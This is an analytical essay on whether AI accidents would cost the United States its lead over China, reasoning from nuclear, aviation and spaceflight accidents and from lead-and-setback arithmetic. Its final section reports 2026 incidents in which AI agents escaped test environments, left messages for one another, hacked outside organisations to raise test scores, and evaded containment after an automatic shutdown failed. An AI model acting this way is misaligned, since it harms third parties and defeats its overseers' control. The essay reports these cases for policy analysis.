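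The number is hard to believe. France and Japan had little oil or gas of their own and governments determined to replace those fuels, while American utilities had cheap coal and more power stations than they could use. A mixture of such countries would probably have pulled ahead of the United States after 1979 even without the accident. Other results in the paper are also hard to believe, such as reactors three times as powerful as the real ones and an American grid with nearly five times its actual capacity. The American nuclear boom had already ended by about 1974. Three Mile Island probably turned the slump that followed into a long halt, and it prevented a number of plants from opening.

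Public opinion shifted a great deal, although the accident did little harm. People living nearby received, on average, less radiation from it than they would normally receive in two days, and Csereklyei notes that thirty years later nobody had attributed a death or an illness to it. But *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and its cover-up, had come out less than two weeks earlier, and the authorities issued an evacuation order based on false information and then withdrew it. According to a CBS News survey cited by FEE, an American free-market foundation, 69 per cent of Americans favoured new nuclear plants in 1977. By 1984, nearly two-thirds opposed them.

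Most of that change came slowly. Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap's 1994 review of the polls shows that the public was about evenly split just after the accident, and that support then recovered for a few months. It fell again when an official report brought the subject back into the news. After an AI accident, a government could therefore underestimate the backlash if it watched only the first polls, but it would also have some time to influence that backlash.

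### Chernobyl, Fukushima and the countries that kept building

Chernobyl was a much worse accident, and construction slowed in many countries at once. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a preliminary draft, counts the reactors operating in 34 countries. After adjusting for each country's own trend, it finds that the yearly growth in a country's fleet fell after 1986 by about one reactor in the 15 democracies and by about 0.3 in the other 19 countries. Part of this difference arose because the democracies had more construction to lose, with about 20 reactors each in 1985 compared with fewer than four in the other countries. The difference is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that democracies suffer more from backlash.

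Counting reactors in operation also dates the American slowdown too late. Makarin and colleagues write that the American fleet grew steeply even after Three Mile Island and stopped growing after Chernobyl. But utilities had ordered the reactors that opened in the early 1980s about ten years earlier, and with no orders since 1978, openings were bound to stop. They had not quite stopped by 1986, since the draft gives 90 American reactors for 1985 and the Fraser Institute gives 112 for 1990.

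Their evidence on who took advantage of the accident is better. They matched campaign donations from coal, oil and gas companies to the votes of members of Congress on nuclear bills. Before Chernobyl, members who received more of this money were no less likely to vote for nuclear power. Afterwards, they were more likely to vote against it, mostly when the vote was close. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but no more likely to speak about other public safety issues. A backlash is stronger when a domestic industry stands to gain from it, and the fossil fuel industry, which opposed nuclear power, was one of the richest in the world.

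Russia's experience after Chernobyl suggests that a country can regain its position in a technology after a disaster if its government wants the influence that exports bring. The accident and the collapse of the Soviet state stopped most reactor construction in the Soviet Union and its successor states for years, but by the 2020s Russia was the world's largest exporter of reactors, with plants under construction in Turkey, Egypt, Bangladesh and India. It sold a different type from the one that exploded and lent its customers much of the money. *Nuclear Power Worldwide* (Sorge, Kemfert and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the exporting countries' geopolitical interests are the main force behind such sales, and that the countries likely to buy a first reactor tend to be less democratic.

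Other countries overtook the United States in reactor construction for reasons that had little to do with the Three Mile Island accident. France committed to an enormous programme in 1974, after the oil shock and five years before the accident. South Korea built its industry on licensed American technology and sold four reactors to the United Arab Emirates in 2009. China started late, limited itself to a few standard designs and supported competing state-owned companies. According to Makarin and colleagues, a Chinese reactor took four to six years to build and cost about $2 billion. The cost of two reactors in Georgia, among the first that American companies had begun in decades, rose from an estimated $14 billion to $23 billion, and the utility finished them in 2023 and 2024. By then, China had about half of the world's reactors under construction.

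The outcome also differs across parts of the nuclear industry, as it might across the five AI races. The United States still has the world's largest fleet of power reactors and never stopped building reactors for submarines and aircraft carriers. But it lost its lead in construction and exports, along with the skilled workforce. CNAS is right that these losses have proved hard to reverse, but a country that had no nuclear scare could have suffered them too if it had needed no new reactors for thirty years.

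The Fukushima accident showed that where an accident happens has little to do with which countries give up the technology. In March 2011, a tsunami disabled the cooling of a Japanese nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan, which had one of the world's largest nuclear industries, suspended all 54 of its reactors and had restarted 14 by the end of 2024. According to Poberejsky and Gex, Japanese spending on nuclear research in 2015 was half its 2010 level. Germany had no accident, but within three days it cancelled its planned extensions of reactor lifetimes, and it eventually closed every plant. China stopped approving new plants for about a year and a half, checked its designs, and then continued with nuclear power.

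Germany's choice makes sense only in light of its earlier politics. It had decided in 2000 to phase out nuclear power and had just reversed that decision, so an organised opposition already had a finished plan. Sweden had reacted similarly to the American accident at Three Mile Island, holding a referendum and resolving to close its reactors by 2010. Chernobyl later brought radioactive rain to Sweden itself, but the government did nothing to speed up the closures, and about two-thirds of the reactors were still running at the end of 2010. Csereklyei cites the political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt, who attributes the referendum largely to short-term party interests.

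Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* counts 420 reactors in operation worldwide in 1989 and 443 in 2019. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) says that development slowed dramatically around the world after the first two accidents. To the extent that the accidents caused this slowdown, they hurt nuclear power as a whole more than they hurt any one country. That is closer to Wooldridge's fear about the Hindenburg than to CNAS's fear about China.

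### The Comet and Boeing

Civil aviation offers a much clearer case of a national lead that passed to a rival. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers for the British airline BOAC in May 1952, when no other country had a comparable aircraft. Even Pan American, the most important American airline, ordered a few. In January and April 1954, two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean, killing 56 people, and the British government withdrew the aircraft's permission to fly. Engineers at Farnborough then pressurised a whole fuselage in a water tank over and over until it split, which showed that repeated flights had weakened the metal.

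An improved Comet began transatlantic service in October 1958. Three weeks later, Pan American started flying the Boeing 707, which carried about twice as many passengers. De Havilland built just over a hundred Comets of all kinds, while Boeing built about a thousand 707s, including military versions, and Britain never regained the lead in large jets.

Boeing would have built a bigger and more economical jet than the Comet even without the crashes. Its directors approved the money for a prototype in April 1952, before the Comet had carried any paying passengers, and the prototype flew in July 1954, three months after the second crash. Boeing already knew how to build large jets from its work on bombers, and an Air Force order for tankers of a similar design paid for part of the factory. The crashes lost Britain the four years in which it would have had the market nearly to itself. Sales in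 those years might have funded a better successor, or the extra time might only have delayed the American lead.

The British also published what they had learned about metal fatigue from the accident, and American manufacturers used it. A country that openly investigates an AI failure could likewise let its competitors learn from the failure without suffering it.

Boeing later suffered such a loss itself. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China was the first country to ground the aircraft, and the United States was one of the last. In 2018, Boeing and its European rival Airbus had each delivered about 800 aircraft. In 2019, Airbus delivered 863 and Boeing 380. Airbus has stayed ahead since, helped by later quality problems at Boeing and by the pandemic.

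But Boeing did not lose most of its customers. Airbus had already sold years of future production, so an airline that cancelled a 737 MAX order would have had a long wait for an Airbus. American regulators cleared the 737 MAX in November 2020, but Chinese airlines did not fly passengers in it again until January 2023. A rival government can thus keep a product out of use in its own market after the country that made it has declared the problem solved, and doesn't have to prove that its reasons concern safety.

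### Challenger and Ariane, and the fire before Apollo

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. NASA did not fly another shuttle for 32 months. While the shuttle was grounded, the United States had few other ways to launch satellites, because it had decided to launch nearly all of them on the shuttle and was closing down production of ordinary rockets. That August, President Reagan permanently ended the shuttle's commercial satellite business.

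Europe's Arianespace had been selling launches on its Ariane rocket since the early 1980s. An Ariane failed in May 1986, four months after Challenger, and Arianespace stopped flying until September 1987. It still resumed a year before the shuttle did, and the improved Ariane 4 followed in 1988. In the 1990s Arianespace launched more than half of the world's commercial satellites. Europe benefited despite its own accident because its halt was shorter and its rocket was designed for the customers NASA had just turned away.

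Europe's Ariane rocket was already winning contracts from the space shuttle before the Challenger accident in 1986, and the shuttle could compete only because the American government charged satellite owners much less than a launch cost. Challenger's loss ended that subsidy, which might not have lasted long anyway. The accident changed little in other areas, and the United States kept its lead in military satellites and planetary science, where customers could not easily switch to European rockets.

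The United States eventually regained the commercial lead. In the 2010s, the American company SpaceX undercut Arianespace with a partly reusable rocket, and by the end of the decade it was launching more commercial satellites than anyone else. The recovery took about thirty years and a new technology. It is an exception to the premise that a country never recovers lost ground, but such a slow recovery would be little help to a government that expects the AI race to be over in five years.

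On 27 January 1967, a fire during a launch-pad test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA had promised to land people on the Moon by the end of the decade, and the Soviet Union was trying to get there first. After the fire, NASA redesigned the hatch, replaced flammable materials in the cabin and stopped filling it with pure oxygen on the ground. The first crewed Apollo flight did not take place until October 1968, about 20 months after the fire, and Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969.

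The United States won the race to the Moon partly because the Soviet Union had setbacks too. In April 1967, the new Soviet spacecraft Soyuz 1 crashed, killing its only cosmonaut, Vladimir Komarov, and the Soviet Union launched no more people for 18 months. If the length of each country's halt is a fair measure of its setback, the Apollo 1 fire shortened the US lead by about two months. The actual loss may have been smaller, because the lunar lander was running late and the Saturn V rocket made its first uncrewed test flight during the US pause. The Soviet Moon rocket also failed in both its launches before Apollo 11.

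The Apollo 1 fire caused little backlash of the kind that matters for AI. Congress held angry hearings, but the government was both the customer and the builder, it still wanted to reach the Moon as much as before, and the fire had not endangered the public. A military AI programme that killed some of its own operators might face similarly little backlash.

### When a lead changed hands

| Accident | Halt | The strongest rival at the time | Who led afterwards |
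|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, 1954 | 54 months | Boeing, with a prototype nearly ready to fly | United States |
| Apollo 1, 1967 | 20 months | Soviet Union, halted for 18 months by its own accident | United States |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | About 30 years without a new start | France, building for its own grid | United States in fleet size; France and later China in construction |
| Challenger, 1986 | 32 months | Arianespace, halted for about 15 months | Europe in commercial launches, until the 2010s |
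| 737 MAX, 2019 | 20 months in the United States | Airbus, sold out for years ahead | Europe in deliveries |

These accidents are famous partly because much changed afterwards, so judging by them would overstate the effect of an ordinary accident. Even among them, the length of the halt alone explains little about whether a lead was lost. NASA's halt to crewed flights in 1967 lasted as long as the American grounding of the 737 MAX, and NASA kept its lead.

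How far along the rival already was mattered more. Britain lost its lead to a company that had started work on a competing aircraft two years before the crashes, and Arianespace had already been flying for years. None of these countries lost its lead to a rival that started work only after the accident. In AI, a country's lead over its nearest competitor at the time of an accident may be a better guide to the damage to its position than the number of victims.

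Whether customers still wanted the product mattered just as much. The American government still wanted to reach the Moon in 1967, so Apollo resumed. Airlines still wanted jets in 1954, so they bought them from whoever could supply them. American utilities did not want more reactors in 1979, so Three Mile Island could stop construction for a generation without a foreign competitor taking over the American market. An accident seems to do the most lasting harm to a technology that is already struggling to cover its costs.

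An accident is more likely to halt a programme when it is clear who is responsible, but that doesn't determine who leads afterwards. De Havilland, NASA and the contractor that built the Apollo cabin were all plainly responsible for their machines, so the public and regulators knew whom to stop. Who led afterwards depended on whether a rival was ready and whether the programme's funders were willing to wait.

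### Whether AI would follow the nuclear pattern

A 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster*, argues against a pessimistic view that was common after the Covid pandemic. According to that view, governments would do little in response to an AI disaster, because they did little to prevent the next pandemic even after Covid killed millions of people and cost the world more than a year's output.

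The post's answer is that a disaster at an AI company would have a well-known culprit, while a pandemic is a natural event with nobody in particular to blame. No deaths have been conclusively linked to Three Mile Island, but according to the post, the accident still let activists regulate American nuclear power until new plants no longer made economic sense. The post predicts that if the press could blame a large technology company for mass deaths, politicians would compete to condemn it and AI research would come close to shutting down.

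The prediction may still be right, but Three Mile Island is poor evidence that an accident would shut down a technology that is still growing fast. The accident did not make American reactors uneconomic, because utilities had stopped ordering them before it happened. Those utilities had a third more capacity than they needed. AI companies are in a very different position, and customers who badly want a product will press a government to let it back on the market.

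Several commenters in the discussion doubt that the culprit would be so easy to see. In one hypothetical scenario, a nuclear warhead goes off in a city. Some experts blame an AI that hacked the controls, while others blame human hackers or terrorists. By the time there is a convincing case against the AI, the public has lost interest and nobody knows which AI it was. Another commenter points out that a laboratory accident may also have caused Covid, and that activists could do little with a complicated story that had no clear point of failure. The Comet's investigators could reassemble the wreckage and reproduce the fracture in a tank, but an AI agent acting through many computers at once might leave much less convincing evidence.

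The replies also disagree about how an accident's size would affect regulation and what the rules would restrict. One expects strong regulation after a large disaster but not after a small one, and thinks small ones are more likely. Another notes that the rules on nuclear power had little effect on the military use of nuclear technology, so AI rules might similarly ban the public from buying powerful chips while letting the laboratories carry on. That would hurt a country's economic adoption of AI without affecting its lead at the frontier. A third fears that Congress would write rules based on its own understanding of AI, and might accidentally forbid some of the more promising safety work.

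Countries sometimes give up a valuable technology at great expense. AI Impacts' case study *Nuclear power* estimates that some countries accept losses of billions or tens of billions of dollars a year, and thousands of lives or more, to avoid nuclear energy. Germany chose to phase out nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in Japan. But Germany wasn't racing other countries to build reactors, and it could buy gas and build wind farms instead. A government that gave up advanced AI would have no such substitute, at least for military purposes.

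One commenter suggests that even frightened governments might hesitate to close AI laboratories because doing so would protect them less than closing nuclear reactors does. A country that closes its reactors removes most of its meltdown risk, whatever its neighbours do. Chernobyl's fallout shows that some risk remains, but a distant reactor is still much less dangerous than a local one. Closing California's AI laboratories would not protect Californians from a system built in another country, and several people in the discussion expected the work to move abroad or continue in secret.

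## How much of a lead a slowdown costs

Britain lost its lead in jet airliners because Boeing's prototype was nearly ready when the Comets crashed. Similarly, whether a slowdown would lose the United States its lead in AI depends on how many months behind China is and whether Chinese companies could keep up their speed if American ones slowed down. American politicians mostly discuss the size of the lead. David Sacks put it at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity.

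### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests of AI models into one score and compares when American and Chinese companies released models that reached the same score. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

This is a backward-looking gap, which measures how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes it from the forward-looking gap, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. After an incident the forward-looking gap matters more, because it is how long a halted leader has before its rival catches up. But it is a forecast, and it depends on how many chips and engineers the follower will have. Even the backward-looking gap fluctuates, because each company releases a model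 only every few weeks or months. A Chinese company looks much closer the week before a big American release than the week after.

The UK's AI Security Institute uses a narrower measure, based on cybersecurity tasks. NDTV reports that the institute found the leading Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) about level with closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 that gap was six to ten months, so China seems to be catching up in cybersecurity. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports a similar finding from Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the performance gap at 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. Percentages are hard to convert into months because the last few points on a test can take much longer to gain than the first few.

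In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk published an analysis of what would happen to Chinese AI if American AI slowed down. It uses a figure of six to seven months for the gap between publicly released American and Chinese models. Its author's own estimate adds about two months for unreleased American models, since Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

The gap may be about to grow. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that the developer Zhipu is late with its next flagship model, and that its competitor Moonshot could go from releasing a major model every six months to taking more than a year for each if it lost all its overseas computing. Tencent's president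 has also told analysts to expect slower training, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. In *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, ChinaTalk estimates that the rule adds six months to the lead, but doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce it. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* adds that the pressure may speed up China's move to its own chips, so the extra lead might not last.

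### How a follower gains from the leader

ChinaTalk calls the advantage of being close behind "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding in another rider's slipstream. If much of China's speed comes from drafting, an American slowdown would slow China too.

The best estimate of how much China gains by following the United States closely, or "drafting", comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP starts from computing power, of which the top American companies have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones. Based on how capability has risen with computing power in the past, that should put the American companies 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that China cuts this lead by about 6.5 months by copying from American models. ChinaTalk thinks drafting as a whole gains China slightly more, and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without it.

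The copying in IFP's estimate is distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Anthropic's Claude models in three months. The Decoder reports that in February Anthropic had already accused three other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for the same purpose. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter rules against them. Moonshot says that its latest gains came from changes to its model's architecture.

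American companies have also begun to defend against distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences, which include hiding the model's reasoning, have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. ChinaTalk doubts that this will stop distillation, because resellers offer access to Claude through proxies outside China and customers can still see a coding agent's actions when its reasoning is hidden. Coding is also where China appears to have benefited most from following American companies.

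Ideas also spread without anyone copying outputs. Epoch AI describes researchers who gossip or change jobs, and laboratories that work out a competitor's method from the little it has published. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Merely knowing that something is possible helps, because a laboratory can then put all its effort into an approach that would otherwise have been a gamble.

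Followers can also buy training material for less than the leader paid. The top laboratories pay a premium for new datasets and for reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. Months later, the suppliers often sell the same material more widely at a much lower price. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* argues that being months behind can therefore reflect later access to this material rather than worse research. If American laboratories stopped ordering new material, followers would presumably have less to buy at a discount.

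A spy can steal research secrets or a finished model even from a laboratory that has stopped work. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal most of it overnight. Chinese companies also smuggle and rent American chips, which would keep running at full speed whatever happened to OpenAI. An American accident would therefore do little to reduce what China gains from theft or from American chips.

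A halt in American releases would hurt China's interim updates first and its next big pretraining run much less. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that measures against distillation mostly affect post-training, the later stage that refines a model for particular tasks, so they mainly affect the smaller releases between flagship models. Pretraining, which builds a model's basic abilities, depends on computing power.

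The estimate could be wrong if Chinese companies are close to American ones because they use their chips better. An American slowdown would then barely affect them. ChinaTalk is unconvinced, arguing that labs with more chips can run more experiments and that efficient Chinese methods also spread to American companies. It also acknowledges that there is little evidence behind IFP's figure and that other estimates vary considerably.

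### What a setback does to the lead

To add drafting to the earlier arithmetic of leads and setbacks, call the old lead L, the leader's setback D and the share of it that the rival also suffers k. Then, purely as an illustration,

new lead = L − (1 − k)D

A 6-month setback cuts a 6.5-month lead to half a month if the rival loses no time (k = 0) and to 3.5 months if the rival loses half as much time as the leader (k = 0.5).

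IFP's estimate can support either value of k, depending on how drafting works. If drafting is always worth 6.5 months to China, a six-month American halt cuts the 13-month lead from computing power to 7 months, and drafting reduces that to half a month. If drafting instead recovers half of whatever lead computing power would give, China makes up only 3.5 of the 7 months, and the other 3.5 remain. The second version seems more realistic, since China would gain little by copying a model barely better than its own. *America First*, a newsletter essay, makes the same point without numbers, arguing that if Chinese companies need American models to progress, it doesn't follow that they could take the lead once those models stopped improving.

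If American companies stopped, China could keep catching up for some months by copying their existing models. It would run short of new models to copy only later, perhaps after the Americans had started again. The lead might therefore shrink to nearly nothing before recovering to 3.5 months, which would be dangerous if being ahead mattered during the low point.

ChinaTalk applies this kind of reasoning to two deliberate slowdowns. Governments might impose either of them after an incident.

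In the first, the United States limits what its companies put into research, for example by capping their computing power or restricting the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to cost a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. The reason is that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous computing power, so giving up a large share of the chips loses less ground than one might expect. On IFP's figures, a 16-fold advantage is four doublings and is worth 13 months, so each halving of American computing costs 3.25 months of the lead that computing power gives. The resulting leads, in months, would be:

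| Computing power American companies use | Lead from computing power alone | Lead if drafting recovers half | Lead if drafting always recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 9.75 | 4.9 | 3.25 |
| A quarter | 6.5 | 3.25 | 0 |

ChinaTalk's optimism thus holds up for moderate limits on either view of drafting. For severe limits, it holds up only if China gains less from the leader when the lead is smaller. The table is also based on the assumption that China gets no more chips than before, although chips that American companies are no longer allowed to use could be sold elsewhere.

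In ChinaTalk's second scenario, companies keep building at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. If they held every model back for an extra six months, their research would lose no time, but their customers and imitators would get each model six months later. If China depended wholly on drafting, its own models would be delayed by up to six months too, so the gap between public models would stay the same and the gap to the models inside American laboratories would widen. If China didn't depend on drafting at all, the public gap would shrink to half a month and the gap to the models inside American laboratories would stay the same. ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve the true lead and perhaps extend it. It thinks American companies would lose some revenue, but not necessarily to Chinese companies.

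ChinaTalk acknowledges that nobody knows what a slowdown would look like in practice, and that China's dependence on American models changes over time. Better defences against distillation or the new rule on rented chips could also change the result. Both scenarios are also orderly, whereas a frightened legislature might respond to a serious accident by stopping research and releases together, with no date for restarting either.

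### Amodei's limit

In a ChinaTalk interview in February 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if American legislation slowed American companies down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he nevertheless proposes a slowdown, partly because of the attack on Hugging Face. He thinks democracies can slow down on their own only as far as their lead allows. In a passage quoted at the start of Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he warns that if they go beyond that limit, "unpaced" Chinese projects will pull ahead.

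In the formula, this means that the setback D must not exceed L, which is correct if k is zero. If the rival is also set back, the limit is L/(1 − k). With a lead of 6.5 months, the United States could slow down by 6.5 months before losing first place if China lost no time, and by 13 months if China lost half as much time. Amodei would like to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research. If the United States slowed down alone, it could stay ahead after a one-year slowdown only if k were above about 0.46, and after a two-year slowdown only if k were above 0.73. Amodei therefore also wants an agreement with China, to the extent that one is possible.

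His company, Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories had come close to American ones only because of their talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation. If distillation is one of the reasons China keeps up, Chinese projects would slow at least a little while American models stood still, which does not fit well with a k of zero.

Amodei proposes widening the lead first, by cutting off chips and distillation. Anthropic has described a future in which this gives the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. But a rival that can no longer draft doesn't slow down when the leader does. Suppose the United States ended all drafting, so that its lead rose from 6.5 to 13 months and k fell from 0.5 to 0. A 13-month setback would still erase its lead, as before, but a shorter one would leave it further ahead. After a six-month setback, for example, its lead would be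 7 months instead of 3.5.

It is also unclear how much of a lead anyone would be willing to give up. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She attributes this largely to exaggerated beliefs about China's progress.

### When cutting corners pays

The same formula shows when a government or company that cared only about its lead would skip a safety measure. Suppose skipping it gains g months and adds p to the probability of an incident. The average loss of lead is then p(1 − k)D, so haste pays when

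g > p(1 − k)D

A month-long test that lowers the chance of a six-month setback by 20 percentage points, for example, saves 1.2 months of lead on average if an incident doesn't delay the rival. If an incident delays the rival half as much as the leader, the test saves only 0.6 months on average. That is less than the month the test takes, so the leader keeps more of its lead on average by skipping it.

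The more countries an AI accident set back, as Chernobyl did with nuclear power, the less it would threaten the lead of the country that caused it. This weakens the competitive reason for caution, which is a problem for the CNAS argument.

The calculation above is correct if the rival slows down because the accident frightens its own government and customers. But if it slows because it has less to copy, it also speeds up when the leader hurries, because it then has more to copy. With k at 0.5, a month gained by skipping the test pulls the rival forward by half a month, so the lead grows by only half a month. The average loss is still 0.6 months, so the test is again worth doing. In general, when drafting is the only link between the two countries, k reduces the gain and the loss by the same proportion, so skipping the test is worthwhile only when g is greater than pD, as it would be without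 drafting.

The average number of months lost is also the wrong measure for a government that thinks the race has a finish line and cares only about who crosses it first. With a lead of 6.5 months, such a government could accept a six-month setback if nothing else went wrong, but would do a great deal to avoid an eight-month one. It would be most careful about accidents big enough to knock it out of first place, and might tolerate small ones until the delays added up.

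### The price of routine precautions

Whether safety precautions threaten a country's lead depends on how much they cost. Scott Alexander estimated this in a 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Under that year's American safety bills, the largest companies would publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks and report the results. He put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that do similar tests, at about $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a company to repeat their work. He expected training GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would be about a thousandth of the total.

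People at AI companies told Alexander that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a figure of 1 per cent of training costs. He added another 1 per cent for further demands, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are. He assumed the United States had ten times China's computing power, so after these costs it could still train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best. On IFP's scale, a 2 per cent rise in cost shortens the lead by about three days.

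Alexander acknowledges that a safety rule might instead add 10 per cent to the cost of training, and that there might be ten such rules. One would shorten the lead by about two weeks. Ten would double the cost of training, which on the same scale would shorten the lead by 3.25 months, or half its present length. But he argues that other policies matter far more. Freely selling advanced chips to China could cut the American advantage from between 10 and 30 times to about two, and some of the loudest opponents of safety rules supported such sales. Their position is inconsistent, but a burdensome set of rules would still shorten the lead by as much.

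Alexander's estimate is also weakest on delay. A percentage of training costs is a reasonable measure for a test that runs alongside other work, but a test that must finish before a release delays that release, however little it costs. If China doesn't depend on drafting, each month of waiting takes a month off the public lead, and spending more can't recover it. He also excludes laws about discrimination and similar harms. He thinks Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses to assess their AI systems every year, could slow the adoption of AI, the area where China is strongest, without adding to the cost of training.

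Halts after incidents have caused delays much longer than three days. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and suggests that a steadier pace might not slow the United States down. That assumes a steadier pace would have prevented these failures, which nobody has shown. A delay at OpenAI also doesn't set the country back if another American company has an equally good model and keeps working. The national lead shrinks only when an incident stops all the country's leading companies, which could happen if it led to a new law or a general loss of confidence.

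Still, rules that cause little delay don't need to achieve much. If the rival keeps going after an incident, a rule that takes three days makes up for that delay, on average, if it lowers the chance of a six-month national setback by about 1.6 percentage points. If the rival's own backlash slows it by three months, the rule has to lower the chance by about 3.3 points. A set of rules that took 3.25 months would have to lower the chance by 54 points in the first case, and could never make up for the delay in the second. Light rules are thus easy to defend even to someone who cares only about the race, but defending heavy ones requires the argument that accidents hurt people. Alexander adds that governments overreact after catastrophes, as they did with aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so light rules now may prevent much more burdensome ones later.

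### If AI does the research

These sums all give every month of lead the same value. That may stop being true if AI systems take over much of AI research, because each generation could then build the next one faster. Amodei thinks this process has been speeding up AI since about the summer of 2026. Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that once the process began, every month of lead would matter for safety as well as power.

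Suppose the best models now improve by one unit of capability a month and later improve by three. A lead of 6.5 months equals 6.5 units now and 19.5 units later, and a one-month halt loses three units instead of one. An accident that caused the same delay would therefore do more damage in the fast period. But each remaining month of lead would also represent more capability, so a leader that kept only half its lead would be 9.75 units ahead, which is more than it is now.

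Faster research could also help a country recover its lead. Parrack puts America's advantage over China in computing power at 9 to 1, lower than IFP's figure for the top companies, and a leading American company's advantage over its Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to 1. Because more chips would mean more AI researchers, he estimates that the American company could do research about 1.9 times as fast from the same starting point. If a halt let China catch up, the American company would be six months ahead again in less than seven months. The advantage would be smaller if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies kept competing with one another, an objection Parrack also considers, and there would be no advantage while the law kept American chips idle. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that the critical period will be 2027 and 2028, when Chinese chipmakers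 will still be behind, so America should still have a computing advantage if an accident happens then.

Chinese companies would probably gain less from following American ones in such a period. Companies would gain most from models they used internally for research, and competitors can't distil a model they can't access. China would therefore start further behind, but its progress would slow less when the Americans stopped, so a long American halt would come closer to the case that Amodei fears.

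## The 2026 incidents and the gap between American and Chinese AI

In 2026, AI agents built by four American companies broke into other organisations' computers, and at least two of those companies stopped part of their training as a result. Chinese developers were only months behind at the time. The year is therefore a first test within AI of two premises of the CNAS argument, that an incident slows the country where it happens and that it slows that country more than it slows rivals. If both are true even of small incidents, the American lead should have shrunk between July and December.

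### Agents outside their test environments

The attack on Hugging Face started as a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack was mainly carried out by a research model that the company never intended to release, running with fewer safeguards than its public models. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work offline and alone. They began looking for answers on outside services, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.

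The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they had read about an extra check in the published version of the test and kept going to pass it. OpenAI's version did not include that check.

Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. One OpenAI team had already noticed an agent leaving messages, and some unauthorised internet access, in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not realise how significant this was, and OpenAI was running the tests again by 8 July. No one can say whether a company with no rivals would have waited longer to resume them. According to Fortune (2026), the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

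Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review, and that one older Claude model had continued an attack after recognising that it was probably inside a real company's system. The UK's AI Security Institute separately reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test.

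Anthropic and OpenAI both blamed their reinforcement-learning environments, according to Fortune. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had held on to its initial belief that it was in a simulation despite evidence to the contrary. Redwood Research, which examined the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI, found that the agents were trying to get a higher score and found no sign of a longer-term scheme. Reinforcement learning also makes the models more capable, so a company can't easily fix the training without interrupting the work that keeps it ahead in the race.

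KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* also lists incidents at Meta and Google. On 5 August Meta said that its Muse model had hacked another company after a misconfigured security test gave it internet access. On 18 September, and only after the Wall Street Journal asked, Google admitted that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

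OpenAI had another incident on September 20, when a research model in training got around the restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

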